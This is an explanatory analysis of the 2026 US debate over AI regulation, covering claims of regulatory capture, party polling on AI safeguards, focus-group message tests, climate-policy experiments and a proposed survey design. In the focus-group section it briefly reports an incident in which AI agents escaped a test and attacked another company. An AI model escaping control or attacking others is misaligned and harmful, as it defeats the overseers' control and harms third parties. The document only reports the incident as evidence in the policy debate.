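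Supporters of regulation also answer that small models can be dangerous too. People can download and modify some of them, and remove most of their safeguards. This is a good reason to worry about exempting small models, but it makes Sacks's argument harder to refute. Congress would have to either cover them, imposing the costs he described on the companies least able to pay, or exempt them and leave out a danger that safety advocates have stressed for years.

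In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had raised a different concern about Amodei's September essay, that a slowdown applied equally to everyone could preserve Anthropic's lead. Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race," had just had two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf wanted regulation, but he saw the self-interest of the people asking for rules as a reason for someone outside the AI industry to write them.

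The split within the industry is hard to reconcile with the simplest charge of regulatory capture, that the rules mainly protect large companies from small ones. Meta and Nvidia could easily afford the fixed costs of compliance, yet Mark Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei. Meta was trying to catch up with the leaders and had reason to fear a limit on speed, while a slowdown might have reduced Nvidia's chip sales to developers.

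So the proposals could help some large companies at the expense of others, as limits on carbon could help a utility with nuclear reactors and hurt one with coal plants. The opponents' motives deserve the same scrutiny, since Sacks is a venture capitalist and venture capital firms invest in the start-ups that fixed costs would hurt most. Having an interest in the outcome does not make the opponents wrong about those costs or Anthropic wrong in its warning about AI.

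### What comments to regulators can show about capture

Large companies could also capture regulators by supplying most of the information they use. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments about AI that people and organizations had sent to ten federal agencies. They began with about 13,700 comments on 40 possible regulations and requests for information. After removing duplicates, very short comments and unusable files, they extracted the research, laws and other sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

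Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters did in comments of the same length, the opposite of what would be expected if businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. Every type of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organizations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. The researchers concluded that they had found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry control over the information regulators receive.

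The study measured what commenters cited, not whether agencies changed their rules in response. Earlier research it reviews found that well-funded commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A company may not need many citations if officials already believe it understands the technology better than anyone else.

Anthropic also circulated its draft bill privately in Congress, and the study did not cover that kind of lobbying. The results therefore cast doubt on one account of how AI companies capture regulators, but they are little help in judging Sacks's accusation, which concerned the content of a proposed law. In a point that applies to both sides, Tran and colleagues draw on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter to argue that a rule matching what a company wanted is not proof of capture, because officials may have had their own reasons to adopt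 it.

### From joint sponsors to a law

Newsweek reported in December that Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the kill-switch bill, was joining Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia to launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It would be the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. A caucus is an informal group that can draft proposals and recruit supporters but cannot bring a bill to the floor.

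Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed something stronger, a committee of members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress created in 1946. The atomic energy committee had authority over legislation, but it also helped promote nuclear power, so supporters of strict AI rules may not want to copy it too closely.

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubted that Congress would "bite the hand that feeds it" by restraining the AI companies. He complained that technology executives write the laws that govern them and pay for politicians' campaigns. The size of the industry's political donations supports part of his complaint, although the donors were divided about regulation.

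Several people can still block the bills. Johnson controls which bills reach the House floor, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire. Sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will hold the majority in both chambers and can schedule the votes themselves. That will remove one of the obstacles that stopped the bills in September.

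Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans will almost certainly keep the 41 seats required to block them. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and Basu thought this made agreement on federal regulation almost unimaginable until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress. If every member votes, 34 senators or 146 representatives can uphold a veto. The sponsors would have to persuade Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, to sign the law, or persuade many Republicans to vote against him.

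## How voters of each party respond to industry warnings

A Republican in Congress who votes to restrict AI may have to defy Trump, but probably not most Republican voters. Most supporters of each party already wanted more AI regulation before company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. It is harder to show that industry warnings did much to create this support.

### How close the parties' voters are

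In September 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit focused on technology and national security, found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations, according to Public Citizen. So few people disagreed that the parties cannot have been far apart. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and accounted for all the disagreement, 90% of them would still have agreed. But someone who wants one mild rule and someone who wants to ban new models can both agree that AI safety and security should be subject to rules.

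*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. The institute asked them to choose between two policies. One would require AI companies to build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The other was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did. Voters chose the safeguards by 78% to 8%.

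In February and March 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 65% said too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 2026). When the center repeated the question in June and July, 68% said too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). In late September, 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

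| Survey in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Prefer mandatory safeguards to no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Support a formal safety review before release | 64% | 66% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
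| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The AI Policy Institute calls the differences between the parties negligible. It interviewed only about 340 Republicans, so a five-point gap is within sampling error. The Annenberg gaps of 22 to 24 points are much too large to be due to chance.

The answers each survey offered probably explain much of this difference. Few people will defend having no rules at all, but Annenberg's respondents could say the government had done about the right amount, and 31% of Republicans did so in the summer. A Republican who wants some rules and thinks the Trump administration already provides them would side with Democrats in the first survey but not in the second. Support for federal oversight also varied with wording within the AI Policy Institute's survey,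 from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question.

### Where agreement weakens

The parties disagree more about the speed of AI development than about safeguards, though even most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults in the same week, gave respondents stronger options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

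Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of likely voters supported Sanders and Casar's proposed pause and ban in a September poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress. But some of those voters may have wanted Congress to act and would have preferred a milder law if the pollster had offered one.

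Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support measures related to security and foreign rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls, and 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported testing the most capable models for national security risks. Still, concern about China does not seem to outweigh caution for most voters. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China. But Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reported that when Fox News asked registered voters to choose in December 2025, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

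In an AI Policy Institute poll, only 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats supported barring states from regulating AI, a policy close to what the House had voted for in May 2025. About half of each party would let states act until Congress passed a law, so many of them might still accept a federal bill that replaced state rules with strong national ones.

Democrats and Republicans disagree much more when a question names politicians. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's first survey, 73% of Democrats and only 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have done a better job on AI regulation than Donald Trump, who beat her in the 2024 election. That 65-point gap was still the smallest among the eight issues in the survey, which included immigration and inflation. Among all respondents, 24% thought the two would have done about the same.

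Neither party has clearly won the issue. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from the same week, Democrats led 42% to 29% among registered voters. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, so many who doubted both parties probably named one anyway. In the same poll, 71% said they preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails.

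### Wanting rules without trusting the executives

Most Americans do not trust the people who run AI companies and want those companies regulated. In the late-September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI company leaders, including 45% who had none. In the same poll, 91% thought it important to establish guardrails, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

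If 74% of Americans distrust industry leaders and 86% want independent standards, at least 60% hold both views. Voters can therefore agree with a chief executive's request for regulation without trusting that executive. Many may want rules because they distrust the companies, whatever they think of the technology.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a survey of 1,099 American adults conducted from May to July 2023. People whose trust in AI companies was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale of support for slowing AI development than otherwise similar people with average trust. The difference shrank to about 0.2 points after adjusting for how risky people thought AI was. After the same adjustment, the link between trust in companies and support for banning advanced AI disappeared.

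Support for slowing down AI was more strongly linked to perceived risk than to trust. People who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk showed about 0.8 points more support. If an executive gives a frank warning to win support for a slowdown, it could make voters more afraid of AI but also more trusting of the company, and the added trust would then offset some of the fear's effect on support. If the links in the survey were causal and a warning raised both perceived risk and trust by one standard deviation, support would still rise by roughly half a point.

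The survey cannot show that distrust causes support for regulation. Its measure of trust included a question about whether AI's creators can control all current and future versions of it. Someone who answers no is already expressing a fear of AI, so the link between distrust and support for regulation may partly reflect that fear.

A later survey did not find the same pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including about 2,000 in the United States. Neither trust in technology firms nor left-right position was significantly linked to agreement that AI requires regulation. The two results may be compatible, because a person who trusts OpenAI can welcome rules in general and still oppose slowing it down. Lundgren and Tallberg also combined countries with very different politics, which could hide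 a link that exists among Americans.

Republicans have recently become the more trusting party. Axios (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. If the pattern that Bullock and colleagues found holds, this trust would make Republicans less willing to slow AI down. But they would not necessarily find an OpenAI executive's warning more convincing, because people can admire a company's products and still think its chief executive exaggerates.

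### Did the warnings change opinion?

Most of the agreement came before the warnings of September 2026. In April 2025, 69% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and by March 2026 the share had risen to 74%. The Gallup, AI Policy Institute and Annenberg surveys were also conducted before the September warnings.

One poll question allows a rough comparison of opinion before and after the industry warnings. In late September, 53% of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the Quinnipiac University Poll described as little changed from March. In between, AI company employees had signed the July letter, Amodei had published an essay asking for a slowdown, and Trump had called the fears a hoax. Opinion shifted more on data centers, which voters could connect to their electricity bills without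 hearing from AI executives. Claims Journal reported that 72% would oppose a data center in their community, up from 65% in March.

Asking voters about daily life is an imperfect test of how they respond to the warnings, because the executives mostly warned about catastrophes. Even about catastrophes, many people had a different worry than the executives did. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

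Earlier industry warnings may still have contributed to the opinions that pollsters measured in 2025. Altman had been asking for regulation since 2023. But over the same years people also started using chatbots, heard predictions about jobs and saw data centers go up nearby, and national trends cannot show how much each factor contributed.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings had not won over most Republicans by late September. About ten days after his post, 54% of them thought AI was developing too fast. The post may have lowered that figure, but there is no earlier result on the same question to compare it with.

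### The Engagious focus groups

In July and August 2026, Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried out arguments about AI risk on separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

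The first script, in late July, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned about them. Engagious found this "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Both conservatives and liberals found catastrophic risks more plausible, an effect Engagious called "sizable."

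Conservatives may have rejected the executives because they suspected a commercial motive, which would fit the theory that a warning loses its force when listeners think the speaker would give it whether or not it was true. But Engagious changed both the source of the warning and the evidence for it. Conservatives may instead find an incident more persuasive than a prediction, whether it comes from Altman or from a scientist they admire.

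The script changed in other ways too. The second version acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants who used AI had not accepted about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have made the whole script more believable.

The rounds took place two to three weeks apart, but most participants had not heard of the incident before, so news coverage of it probably does not explain the improvement. However, Engagious did not randomly assign people to scripts, and the August groups may simply have been easier to convince. Two unusually skeptical people make up a fifth of a ten-person focus group. Engagious was also looking for a message that would win support for AI safeguards, which is a reason to discount its enthusiasm for the second script, but less of a reason to discount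 its admission that the first failed with conservatives.

It also found that participants in the first round supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, a finding that may matter more to Congress. These policies included government testing of AI systems, incident reports from companies, and a way to turn off AI in a crisis. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but were more receptive to particular measures. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Moderate rules may therefore win support without a warning about catastrophe. Such a warning may be more important for measures that make little sense unless the danger is large, such as a long wait between models.

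### Evidence from climate policy

Menon, Nissen and Osgood (2025) studied a similar question about climate change in *Climate regulation's effects on businesses and public support for climate action*. They tested how people respond when told that new rules will hurt some companies more than others. In February 2023, they randomly divided 2,000 Americans into three groups. One group of 800 read that climate rules would be especially costly for small and medium-sized companies, some of which might close, and would hurt large companies less. Another 800 read the same message, but with heavy polluters hurt more and cleaner companies hurt less. The remaining 400 read nothing. Everyone then rated their support for new climate regulations on a seven-point scale.

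People who read that big companies would cope better were, on average, about 0.45 points less supportive of the rules than those who read about polluters. The drop was 0.57 points among people with a colder view of big corporations and 0.31 among those with a warmer one. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, income and party. Reading about big companies also made people somewhat more likely to think the rules would harm businesses that had done nothing wrong.

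This is close to Sacks's objection that Amodei's plan favors big labs. The experiment suggests that such an argument could reduce support for AI rules, perhaps most among people in both parties who already dislike large corporations. But the experiment's text described small businesses closing, whereas Amodei's plan would exempt most small developers. Menon and colleagues also did not tell participants that big companies had asked for the rules. Learning that might make voters more suspicious or persuade them that the danger is real.

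Voluntary action by companies is another kind of signal. Kaitlin Raimi of the University of Michigan and her colleagues had people read about either business or government efforts to limit climate change. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021), reading about business efforts increased support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives and moderates. But it also made those two groups less concerned about climate change, and so less supportive of government policies, and the two effects canceled each other out.

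Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model could likewise lead a conservative to take the problem more seriously, because the company acted without being told to, and then to conclude that companies can handle it. The White House accord carries the same risk. Unlike a retailer that installs solar panels, however, a company that delays its own product is admitting that the product worries it, so voters may respond differently to AI.

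Party cues could affect voters more than anything a company does. In *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal*, Benegal and Green (2022) showed 2,008 American adults six climate policies in the spring of 2019. They presented four as Democratic proposals that Republicans criticized and two as Republican proposals that Democrats criticized. They varied the cost at random.

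| Policy | Party behind it | Support among Democrats | Support among Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed green jobs | Democrats | 66% | 27% |
| Renewable electricity by 2050 | Democrats | 69% | 31% |
| Fund for adapting to extreme weather | Democrats | 66% | 25% |
| Reforestation | Democrats | 74% | 44% |
| Carbon fee, with the money returned to the public | Republicans | 39% | 53% |
| Research on nuclear power and carbon capture | Republicans | 39% | 59% |

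Cost had little effect on support for most of the policies. The clearest exception was the adaptation fund, where support fell from 52% with no stated price to about 41% at the medium and high prices. Party mattered far more than cost. Democrats were 14 points less likely than Republicans to support the carbon fee, even though they usually worry more about climate change.

The effect of the party labels is less certain than the table suggests, because each policy always carried the same label. Some Democrats may have disliked the carbon fee itself, and some Republicans would have opposed guaranteed jobs whoever proposed them. Benegal and Green randomized only the cost, so the experiment gives good evidence about the effect of cost, but weaker evidence about the effect of the labels.

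The AI Policy Institute found small gaps between Republicans and Democrats when it asked about AI safeguards without attributing them to either party. If Trump campaigned against a bill and Democrats campaigned for it, support among Republicans could fall well below the 77% who preferred mandatory safeguards to no regulation. The effect may be weaker than it was for climate change, because voters had had decades to learn which party cared more about that issue, and many have not yet decided which party they trust on AI.

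### Testing the messenger

The Engagious tests are the best evidence that a warning's source affects conservatives and liberals differently, but that evidence is weak. The three climate experiments make it plausible that voters care who gains from a rule and which party supports it, though none tested a warning from an executive. It is reasonable to expect an AI leader's warning to persuade some liberals and few conservatives, but a good experiment that found otherwise would be enough reason to change that view.

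Such an experiment would keep the warning the same and change only what people learn about its source. Researchers could randomly assign Democrats and Republicans to one of five versions:

| Version | What people read |
|---|---|
| A | No warning |
| B | A warning with no named source |
| C | The same warning from the head of an AI company |
| D | Version C, plus evidence that the proposed rule would cost the company money |
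| E | Version C, plus evidence that the rule would hurt the company's rivals more |

Comparing B with C would show the effect of the executive, and comparing D with E would show whether voters give more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's interest. In versions B to E, a coin flip for each person could decide whether the text included a real incident. This would separate the two changes that Engagious made together. A second coin flip could decide whether people also read that Trump had called such fears a hoax.

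The researchers could ask people to choose between a voluntary agreement and a law that lets the government delay a dangerous model. They should not ask whether guardrails are important, because 91% of adults already think so, which leaves little room for an increase. They should also ask people why they think the speaker gave the warning, and repeat the main question a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasts.

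The researchers would need about 8,000 people, half from each party, so that about 800 Democrats and 800 Republicans read each version. If naming the executive moved one party 10 points more than the other, the researchers would then have about an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference, they would need about 32,000 people.
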